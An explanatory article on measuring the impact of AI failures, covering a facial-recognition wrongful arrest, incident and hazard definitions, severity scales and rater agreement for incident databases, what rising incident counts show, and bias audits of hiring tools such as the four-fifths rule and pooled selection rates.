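# Impact assessment of AI failures: how bias, privacy violations and safety problems are measured and reviewed

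## What does it mean to assess the impact of an AI failure?

Assessing the impact of an artificial intelligence (AI) failure means finding out whom a system harmed, how badly, and how much of the harm the system itself caused. Such failures include hiring software that turns away one sex more often than the other, leaks of personal data, car crashes and wrongful arrests. Companies, public bodies, courts and outside researchers carry out these assessments. Some assess a system before it is used, to judge what it might do, and others only after something has gone wrong.

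One wrongful arrest shows what an assessor has to settle. In July 2025 officers arrested Angela Lipps, 50, outside her home in Tennessee. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained a warrant against her for bank thefts there. Her picture had turned up in a search with facial recognition software, which compares a photograph with a database of known faces and returns likely matches. Lipps spent more than five months in custody. She left jail on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. This account comes from her $10 million lawsuit, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

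The police did not establish what had happened until March 2026. That month the Fargo department said it had used the right safeguards, but a week later its chief, Dave Zibolski, apologised for mistakes, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run their software on the photo in a fake ID the suspect used. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance pictures of the suspect. The software may therefore have matched the face on the ID correctly, but nobody had used it to compare Lipps with the woman in the bank. According to Lipps's complaint, she did not resemble that woman in build, features or tattoos.

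The complaint also alleges that Lipps lost her home, her car and other belongings while she was in jail, went without her medication and dentures, and has lived in fear since. Money can replace the car and perhaps the home, but it can't give back the five months she spent in jail.

It is harder to say how much of this the software caused. West Fargo's police had the same match in a similar case and charged nobody, for lack of evidence, so the match alone did not make an arrest inevitable. But without it, Fargo's detectives would have had no obvious reason to look at a woman in Tennessee who had never been to North Dakota. According to the complaint, Lipps sat in a Tennessee jail for several months while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. If Tennessee would have jailed her for those even if Fargo had never asked for her, the failure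 accounts for fewer than five months of her time in jail.

### Incident, hazard and harm

Anyone who wants to count or compare such events needs a rule for what belongs in the count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, built its rule around harm that has actually occurred. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

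- injury to people, or other damage to their health;
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The definition of an incident includes both "use" and "malfunction", so it covers deliberate misuse and systems that worked as their makers intended.

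The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI harm, defines incidents differently. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated". The editors use "alleged" because they record what public sources claim and do not rule on every fact. Including "near harm" means that events that almost caused harm also count as incidents. The guide uses a separate term, "AI issue", for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has yet detected.

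An example in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) shows how the two definitions differ. When the sun is at a certain angle, a self-driving car fails to detect a red light and drives through it.

| What happens at the crossing | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| The car injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident |
| A pedestrian jumps clear at the last second | Hazard | Incident (near harm) |
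| The crossing is empty | Hazard | Issue |

The pedestrian's jump matters because the database counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. The guide's example is a bank employee who stops a customer from paying a fraudster who is using a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify.

Some events count for the OECD but probably not for the database. Perset and Aranda say that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright and so cause harm before the model is widely used. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data for AI training; the AI must have contributed to the harm.

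People across the field disagree about whether near misses should count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that most policy definitions require realised harm, while broader ones also include events that could have caused it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, covers events in which AI systems "cause or nearly cause harm". The OECD's pair of terms is more useful for judging impact because it separates actual harm from near misses. Near misses still deserve their own record, since the conditions that led to them can recur.

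Both definitions list kinds of harm without explaining what harm is. Atherton and McGregor come closest with their threshold for inclusion, "a documented adverse consequence that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction". A chatbot outage that merely annoys thousands of users doesn't meet this threshold, but an unjustified account suspension may.

### What kind of harm, and to whom

Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, a damaged car or lost income, is material, so a third party can observe and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or damage to a company's reputation, generally can't be observed directly, though its consequences may be visible. People who classify incidents disagree more often about intangible harm. For example, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match in 2020 kept following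 a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would classify the result as an inconvenience, and others as emotional distress.

Severity, meaning how bad a harm is for the people it affects, needs its own scale because an intangible harm can be more serious than a tangible one. Hoffmann and Frase class civil rights violations as intangible harms, so the car that Lipps lost is a tangible harm, while her wrongful detention, which most people would think far worse, is largely an intangible one. Intangible harms can still be provable, since a jail keeps records of whom it held and for how long.

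Lipps was harmed as an individual and knew it, but a group can suffer harm that no single member can see. If a recruitment tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men, each woman sees only her own rejection, which could have many causes. Only someone who can compare all the applicants can see the pattern. Harm to society is even more diffuse. Perset and Aranda include damage to the political system and the rule of law, which may have no identifiable victim.

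Event-by-event records work best for individual cases. If a study reports a pattern without identifying particular cases, Atherton and McGregor classify it as an issue rather than an incident, so a harm can affect thousands of people without adding to the incident count. The OECD wording is broader, because a "series of events" can be one incident and small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. But it does not settle how to count harm from one model that affects many people or arises in many separate deployments, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems.

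### Exposure and the counterfactual

Suppose a bank replaces its telephone help desk with a chatbot, and in the first month 40 customers complain that wrong advice cost them money. To interpret that count, an assessor needs to know the exposure, which is the number of people, decisions or miles over which the system could have done harm. If 1,000 customers used the chatbot, one in 25 complained. If 1,000,000 used it, one in 25,000 did. This rate measures how risky each use is, but the assessor also needs the count, because 40 people are out of pocket in both cases.

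The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people without the AI system, or without its failure. Say that the old help desk would have drawn 35 such complaints from the same customers in the same month. The excess rate is then

(observed complaints − expected complaints) ÷ exposure = (40 − 35) ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%

at the small bank, and five in a million at the large one. Five of the 40 complaints, one in eight, are extra.

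The 35 cannot be observed, so it has to be estimated, perhaps from the previous year's complaints or from a comparable bank. If the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 40, the excess could be anywhere from ten to zero. The excess is also a net figure. If the chatbot misled 20 customers whom a human would have advised correctly, and spared 15 whom a human would have misled, the difference would still be five, even though 20 people would have a grievance.

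Published counts of AI failures often leave out how many times the system was used and what would have happened without it. Over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years have involved facial recognition, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, and the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, lists people by name, including Lipps. A dozen wrongful arrests from 10,000 searches would suggest a dangerous practice, while a dozen from 10 million would suggest a rare error. The count also doesn't show how many wrongful arrests police would have made without the software, and they would have made some, because eyewitnesses also pick out the wrong person.

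Assessors can't calculate a rate from a single event, so they ask a yes-or-no question instead. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Hoffmann and Frase apply a similar test to two crashes. In Delhi in 2017, a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check, so the train's AI had no part in the harm. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian. The death counts as an AI harm because the car's AI model had difficulty classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late.

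A system can pass this test without being the only cause, or even the main one. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) therefore lets people who report an incident choose as many as apply from a list of possible links between the system and the incident. The system may have been the direct cause or a contributing factor, or it may have failed to act when it should have. It may also have worked as intended while people relied on it too heavily, misused it, made errors in building or operating it, or broke the law by using it. By the police's own account, the Lipps arrest fits at least "contributing factor" and operator error, and arguably overreliance too. None of these labels gives the system's share of the cause as a percentage, and there is probably no defensible way to calculate one for a single arrest.

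### Before use and after a failure

Before an AI system is used, the assessor works out what could go wrong and judges how likely and how bad each outcome would be. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests before release cover only the failures somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions, and that real use may produce others. After a failure, the assessor knows some of the harm and has to trace its causes and find the other people affected. This later assessment often depends on the earlier one. The bank in the example can estimate its 35 complaints far better if somebody kept records of the old help desk before closing it.

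An AI system's provider and deployer hold most of the evidence. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, can test it before release and often has its technical records. The deployer, which uses the system, knows where and on whom it was used. In the Lipps case the deployer was the West Fargo department, but Fargo's police, who never ran the software, made the decision that put her in jail.

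Organisations that assess their own failures have an interest in the result. After an internal review, Fargo's interim police chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that "our initial investigation could have been more complete". Lipps's lawyers said in a statement to MPR News that it appeared the department "did not undertake basic investigative efforts" before it sought the warrant.

Outsiders provide some of the missing information about AI failures. Regulators can demand documents, and the EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Journalists find cases that no company has disclosed, and their articles supply much of the material in public incident databases. Researchers compare many cases or test systems themselves, usually without access to internal records. Human reports remain useful alongside automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud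 services in which humans, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

A court decides a narrower question: whether a particular defendant broke the law and owes a remedy. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a suit over a similar arrest to go ahead, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge could rule on what a detective may do with a match without knowing how often matches are wrong. Lipps's own suit is at an earlier stage, and the city of Fargo has asked a federal judge to dismiss it, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

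## How is the severity of an incident rated, and what do incident counts show?

A common scale of severity helps a regulator with a thousand incidents and a small staff decide which to look at first. The MIT AI Incident Tracker applies one to the AI Incident Database. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to rate incidents and has classified about 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the project's home page.

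### From a news report to a rating

Members of the public and specialists submit reports, many of them news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review them. The tracker then sends a language model two separate requests for each incident (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The first contains all the raw reports, which the model uses to summarise the incident, list the harms by category, and sort the incident by type of risk and by cause. The second contains only the structured list of harms, and the model gives each category a severity level.

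Mylius split the work because commentary in the original reports was contributing to wrong ratings. A newspaper may call a chatbot's mistake terrifying, or quote a campaigner who expects worse to come, and a model that reads this may rate severity by the tone of the report. But if the first step misses a harm, the second can't add it, because it never receives the reports. The tool stores a short justification for every decision, so a person can trace a bad rating back to the step that produced it.

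The categories come from Hoffmann and Frase's framework, which they wrote at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase named kinds of harm but left severity, and how widely a harm spreads, to future versions. Mylius added the severity scale and used ten categories:

- physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss and environmental damage, which are broadly the tangible harms;
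- toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human and civil rights, harm to democratic norms and infringement of privacy, which are broadly the intangible ones.

The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. The lowest severity level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A car crash that had nothing to do with elections is therefore rated "Negligible" for democratic norms, and most incidents get that rating in most categories.

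### The five levels

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) printed a version of the scale with its thresholds in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted it from the CSET framework and Mylius's work, and had 272 experts use it to judge future risks in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Three of the scale's ten columns read roughly as follows.

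| Level | Injury | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None or minor | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
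| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The bands are wide. Each of the middle three levels for money covers a hundredfold range, and level 4 for injury runs from about a hundred casualties to a million deaths. The money column also has a gap between levels 4 and 5, which the study does not explain, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The privacy column rates incidents mainly by the number of people affected, whereas a severity formula designed for data breaches starts from the kind of data exposed.

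Suppose a fault in an AI billing system overcharges 3,000 people by $400 each. The total loss is $1.2 million, which is above the $1 million ceiling for level 2, so the incident is rated level 3. If the fault is instead discovered in two cities and the database records it as two incidents of $600,000, each is rated level 2. The customers have lost the same amount, but a search for level 3 incidents will not return either record.

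The example also shows that the scale measures total loss, not how severely each person is affected. An AI error that costs a family their $300,000 home rates level 2, lower than one that costs 3,000 people $400 each. Similarly, neither of the first two levels in the rights column fits Angela Lipps's five months in jail, because level 1 covers only "minor inconveniences" and level 2 describes severe restrictions that affect thousands of people.

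A level also doesn't mean the same thing in every column. In the table, a single death and a loss of $1 million are both at level 3. Mylius does not claim that levels are equivalent across categories, and Saeri and colleagues warn that "authoritarian lock-in", which they put at level 5, might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

One remedy for the splitting problem is to rate related incidents together. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. One criterion is whether an incident shares a root cause with earlier ones in a set period. If it does, assessors rate the whole cluster as one incident, so the two billing incidents would again count as a single $1.2 million loss at level 3. The idea comes from the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, under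 which firms must add up computer failures that have the same cause.

A cluster normally has to reach level 4 and cross borders to qualify for escalation. The severity test does not apply to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a developer's loss of control over its system, because waiting for confirmed harm in these cases could mean acting too late. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classed five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

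Two of the five exposed a gap in the severity scale, which has no rule for combining level 3 ratings from several categories. One was a wave of sexualised or otherwise non-consensual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, about 6,700 images an hour at its peak, and the other was psychological harm to chatbot users. By the scale's numerical descriptions, each reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. Yet the paper also reports that both passed the level 4 test once the assessors had clustered them, apparently because the assessors relied on their own judgement rather than the written thresholds.

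### Do raters agree?

A scale is of limited use if two careful readers of the same reports choose different levels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of this. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and, working separately, rated each in ten harm categories, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

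κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa here weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the two reviewers' levels, so a 2 against a 3 counts as one and a 1 against a 4 counts as nine. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers scored 0.31, which is conventionally considered "fair". They scored 0.56 when they sorted the same incidents into the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act.

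The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels, and the researchers tested eight language models against them. Several matched or beat 0.31 on severity, with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 scoring highest. This is somewhat encouraging for the tracker, but 0.31 is a low bar, and the comparison probably favoured the models, since a label that two people have discussed is likely easier to match than another reader's first impression. Haiku 4.5 was also the least stable of the eight, giving consistent answers on repeated runs only 69% of the time across all the classification tasks, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

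Mylius had earlier checked some ratings by hand and estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two levels away from a human's. In the money column, a two-level difference means the larger loss could be a hundred or more times the smaller one. These differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers, much as people disagree more about intangible harm.

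Some of this disagreement comes from the incident reports, so better models will not remove all of it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable. For example, an article written the day after a data leak may not include the number of people affected, and raters cannot supply it.

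Agreement is higher when the task is simpler. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested a yes-or-no decision on whether an incident matched a given topic. Agreement between the model and people averaged 0.69 for injuries from driverless cars and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between people. The test involved only a few raters, and one model-human pair agreed perfectly on chatbots, which made the researchers suspect that the answers had leaked.

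On this evidence, severity ratings are good enough for deciding which incidents a person should read first, but not for quoting as findings about individual incidents.

### Comparing kinds of harm

Severity numbers only put the levels in order, so averaging them is not a reliable way to compare kinds of harm. For example, if two privacy incidents both rate 3 and two financial incidents rate 1 and 4, the averages are 3 and 2.5, and privacy looks worse. Numbering the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 instead would keep the same order but change the averages to 3 and 5.5. Financial harm would then look worse, although the incidents are the same.

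Adding levels fails for the same reason. Two level 2 losses could total anywhere from $20,000 to almost $2 million, so "2 + 2" doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm.

Saeri and colleagues average the severity levels, which hides differences in the chance of catastrophe. Competition between AI developers and AI systems with dangerous capabilities both have a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance. These percentages are more informative than the averages, but they depend heavily on the threshold for level 5, the catastrophic level. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody takes extra precautions, on a scale where a $100 billion loss is enough to count as catastrophic. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, one of which set the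 threshold at 800 million deaths, put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%.

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to compare harms using nothing but order. They worked with 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository, another public database. Each annotation records a kind of harm and who suffered it. The severity comes from a ranking of nine groups, with artists and content creators at the bottom, vulnerable groups seventh, government eighth and the general public at the top. For each kind of harm, the method has three steps:

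1. Work out what share of the annotations concerns each group.
2. Go up the ranking from the bottom and plot a curve, with the running total of those shares on the horizontal axis and the group's rank divided by nine on the vertical axis.
3. Take the area under the curve. This is the AIH score, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the harm falls mostly on groups near the top.

Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

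That conclusion depends heavily on the ranking of groups. Political harms mostly affect governments and the public, which the ranking puts at the top, so political harm was unlikely to score low. Randomly swapping a few neighbouring groups barely changed the order of the harms, but under the most extreme rankings, the score for political harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. The researchers describe their ranking as illustrative and invite users to choose their own. That is reasonable, but it means the result largely reflects the ranking a user chooses.

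The method doesn't quite escape averaging either. With nine groups, the area under the curve works out as

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ 9

so political harm's 0.85 is simply an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. Nobody has to say how much worse one rank is than the next, but the formula treats every step as the same size. Vei and colleagues themselves show that their score is a rescaled version of an older index from cyber-risk research, which computes an average rank.

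Two of the same researchers studied the problem again in September 2026, using the tracker's own ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) covers 1,498 incidents. The tracker had rated each incident for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories, for a total of 44,940 ratings. Malicious content had the highest AIH score for direct harm (0.359), and environmental harm had the lowest (0.250).

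They then used a method that doesn't use the level numbers in its calculations. It extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is shared in a population, to several quantities at once. For each kind of harm, the researchers counted incidents in a table with a row for each of the five severity levels and columns for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For every possible selection of rows, they calculated the share of the rows it contained and its share of each column's total. In the paper's practice example, which has two columns, the rows (1, 4) and (2, 3) together make up 2/5 of the rows, 3/19 of the first column and 7/29 of the second. These three fractions are the coordinates of a point. The solid shape that encloses all such points is the Lorenz zonoid, and it is larger when the incidents are spread less evenly over the rows. Two versions of the Gini index,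 the standard measure of inequality, each express this unevenness as a single number.

Environmental harm now ranked first on both indices, followed by damage to infrastructure, damage to property, physical harm and harm to democracy, with malicious content last. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the leading categories "may warrant closer examination", but caution that a high value does not by itself mean a harm is more severe or more common.

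The caution deserves more weight than the suggestion. The indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the five levels, regardless of which level they are concentrated on. Here they are concentrated on level 1, which includes incidents with no harm of that kind. The first index would be 0.462 if every incident in a category were on one level. Environmental harm tops the list at 0.461 because the tracker recorded almost none of it. The second index ranks the categories in exactly the reverse order of the AIH ranking for direct harm.

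Reporting how many incidents reach each level is simpler and avoids both problems. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents rate level 1, and ten rate level 5. Readers can understand these counts without deciding how much worse a 5 is than a 4. The counts also make odd results easy to spot. In the Delphi study's version of the scale, level 5 means a loss of at least $100 billion. Few AI incidents can have cost that much, so a person should check those ten ratings before anyone relies on them.

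### What a rise in the count means

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. The database's editors keep adding incidents from earlier years, so all of these totals may change.

The count depends on three things at once:

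recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

Only the incident count, on the left-hand side, is known. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, and the same share of harms reached the database, a 55% rise in incidents means harm per use fell by about 22%. If use and harm per use both stayed the same, but the database recorded 15.5% of all harms instead of 10%, the count would also rise by 55%. The count alone isn't enough to tell these cases from one in which AI did become more dangerous.

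The third factor is the hardest to determine. Reporting to the database is voluntary, and most reported incidents have already appeared in the press. Stanford HAI notes that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Some harms, such as a celebrity deepfake, are also easier to cover than a gradual loss of jobs because they have a specific date, victim and picture. Of the 1,498 incidents in the zonoid study, 567 fell under malicious use of AI and only 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harm. The tracker rates incidents one at a time and does not capture harms that build up over many events.

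Incident counts also depend on how incidents are defined and collected. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both series rise steeply, which Stanford HAI treats as a consistent picture. But the two series are not independent, because both rely heavily on the news and would rise together if journalists simply wrote more about AI failures.

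A survey has a known denominator, so it can show what share of organisations had incidents. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those that had any, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that failures became more frequent at affected organisations, as far as their managers knew and were willing to say. The survey covers harm at organisations that use AI, so it would miss, for example, a pensioner who loses savings to a voice-cloning scam.

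*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies' own disclosures could serve as an alternative to press reports. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. The researchers pooled 9,001 incidents from three public databases. For 1,901 of them, they could compare an involved company's filings from before and after the incident, checking whether each mentioned that type of risk, out of 24 types.

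| Did the filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Even these figures overstate what the companies disclosed, because a general sentence about the risks of AI could count as a match. The filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned of the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. They never mentioned the kind involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

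Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to the filings' purpose, which is to protect investors. A harm that costs the company nothing has no obvious place in them. Disclosure has improved, with the share of incidents whose risk type appeared in neither filing falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but harms to society remained almost entirely absent from the filings. The study also leaves out companies not registered with the commission, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

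The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, less than 2%. Nearly all the rest are on public record because someone outside the company noticed and wrote about them. A company with no recorded incidents may therefore be careful or just obscure. Five large companies account for 76% of the matched incidents, but the data can't show how much of that share is due to worse systems, how much to more users, and how much to more reporters watching.

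Incident reports are still useful for questions that don't need a denominator. One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen, which is enough reason to test other systems for it. The reports also show that at least 362 events met the database's standard in 2025. Several reports of incidents with the same cause can reveal a fault that each victim would have taken for bad luck, as with the two halves of the billing error.

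Such patterns are easier to find when reports are sorted by technology and kind of harm. Mylius told TIME that trends are "very, very difficult" to see because the database groups different technologies together. A driverless-car crash and a voice-cloning fraud have almost nothing in common except the label "AI", so a total that includes both is of little use for understanding either. Sorting the reports can at least help an investigator decide where to look.

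## How does a bias audit measure unequal treatment?

A bias audit checks whether a system's results or errors differ between groups, such as sexes or races. A rejected applicant can't see such a pattern from their own case alone, so the auditor collects the system's decisions about many people or tests the system on invented ones.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest audit counts how many people in each group applied and how many of them the tool advanced. The share advanced is the group's selection rate. Dividing that rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio. If a tool advances 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67.

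US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, which is why people call this the four-fifths rule. But when few people apply, a ratio of 0.67 can come about by luck. Auditors therefore also test whether the gap is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would plausibly produce. A common method is the two-sample z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ q(1 − q) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

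Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and q is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the size of gap that chance alone typically produces. In the example it is about 0.07, so z is 0.20 ÷ 0.07, or roughly 2.8. The usual threshold is 1.96, because if the tool treated women and men alike, z would be that far from zero only 5% of the time. With 20 women and 20 men and the same two rates, z would be 1.3, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance. A tool has an adverse impact on a group if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

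The 0.8 line is a convention, and a tool can pass it despite a large gap between groups. If a tool screens 10,000 women and 10,000 men and advances 51% of the women and 60% of the men, the difference is nearly 13 standard errors, yet the ratio of 0.85 passes. The rule also compares only selection rates. A tool that advances 75% of women and 90% of men passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it rejects women two and a half times as often.

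The four-fifths rule is losing its official standing. In December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines that contain it, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* notes that employers can still be liable for practices that disproportionately shut out one group. The agency also stopped requiring tens of thousands of companies to report their workforce demographics, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), so outsiders will have less data to check. The impact ratio is still used, for instance under New York City's audit law.

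### How pooling hides a disparity

Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software, screened applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored at least 0.5 got a "recommend". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,197,168 of these applications, submitted by 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

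The researchers counted "do not recommend" as a rejection. They could not see what each employer did next, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than a hiring manager is likely to read.

The results pass the test when the applications are pooled. Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applications and 58.3% of White ones, a ratio of 0.90. The company's researchers had earlier pooled their data in the same way and found nothing that would call for scrutiny. An average across positions, 0.839, also passes.

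People apply to individual jobs rather than to a pool of jobs, and the federal guidelines call for assessing each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 (10.62%) of the 772 positions they could test. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

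Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. In the invented numerical example below, 1,000 people from each group apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group X advanced | Group Y advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
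| Job 1 | 30% | 60% | 0.50, against X |
| Job 2 | 70% | 40% | 0.57, against Y |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, but both jobs fail badly. If each job had advanced both groups at the higher rate, 300 more members of X would have got through in the first job and 300 more members of Y in the second. These are different people, so the two losses don't offset each other.

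Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that exists in no single job. Suppose an employer advances 20% of applicants for one job and 60% for another. In group X, 800 of 1,000 people apply for the first job and the rest apply for the second. In group Y, only 200 of 1,000 apply for the first. The pooled rates are 28% for X and 52% for Y. The ratio of 0.54 would look like strong evidence of discrimination, even if both groups advanced at the same rate within each job.

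Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the published audits had led her to expect an example of best practice. Pymetrics did try to remove bias from each model before use, and a study it funded confirmed this for seven models. But a check during training can only use data the company already has, and people who later apply for a particular job may play the games differently. This may be why models that passed in training failed in use.

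### How many people, and how certain

For each position with adverse impact, Bommasani and colleagues also estimated how many more Black or Asian applications pymetrics would have recommended at the rate of the most selected group. The total was 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications. Since 39,986 Black applications went to the affected positions, the average gap there was about 29 percentage points, compared with six in the pooled data.

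The shortfall of 11,513 is the number of additional Black applications that would be recommended if the lower rate were raised to close the gap and every other rate stayed the same. This would increase the total number of recommendations. An employer with a fixed number of interview places would have to equalise the rates partly by advancing fewer people from the favoured group, so fewer than 11,513 Black applications would gain. The shortfall is therefore a better measure of the size of the gap than of how many interviews people lost.

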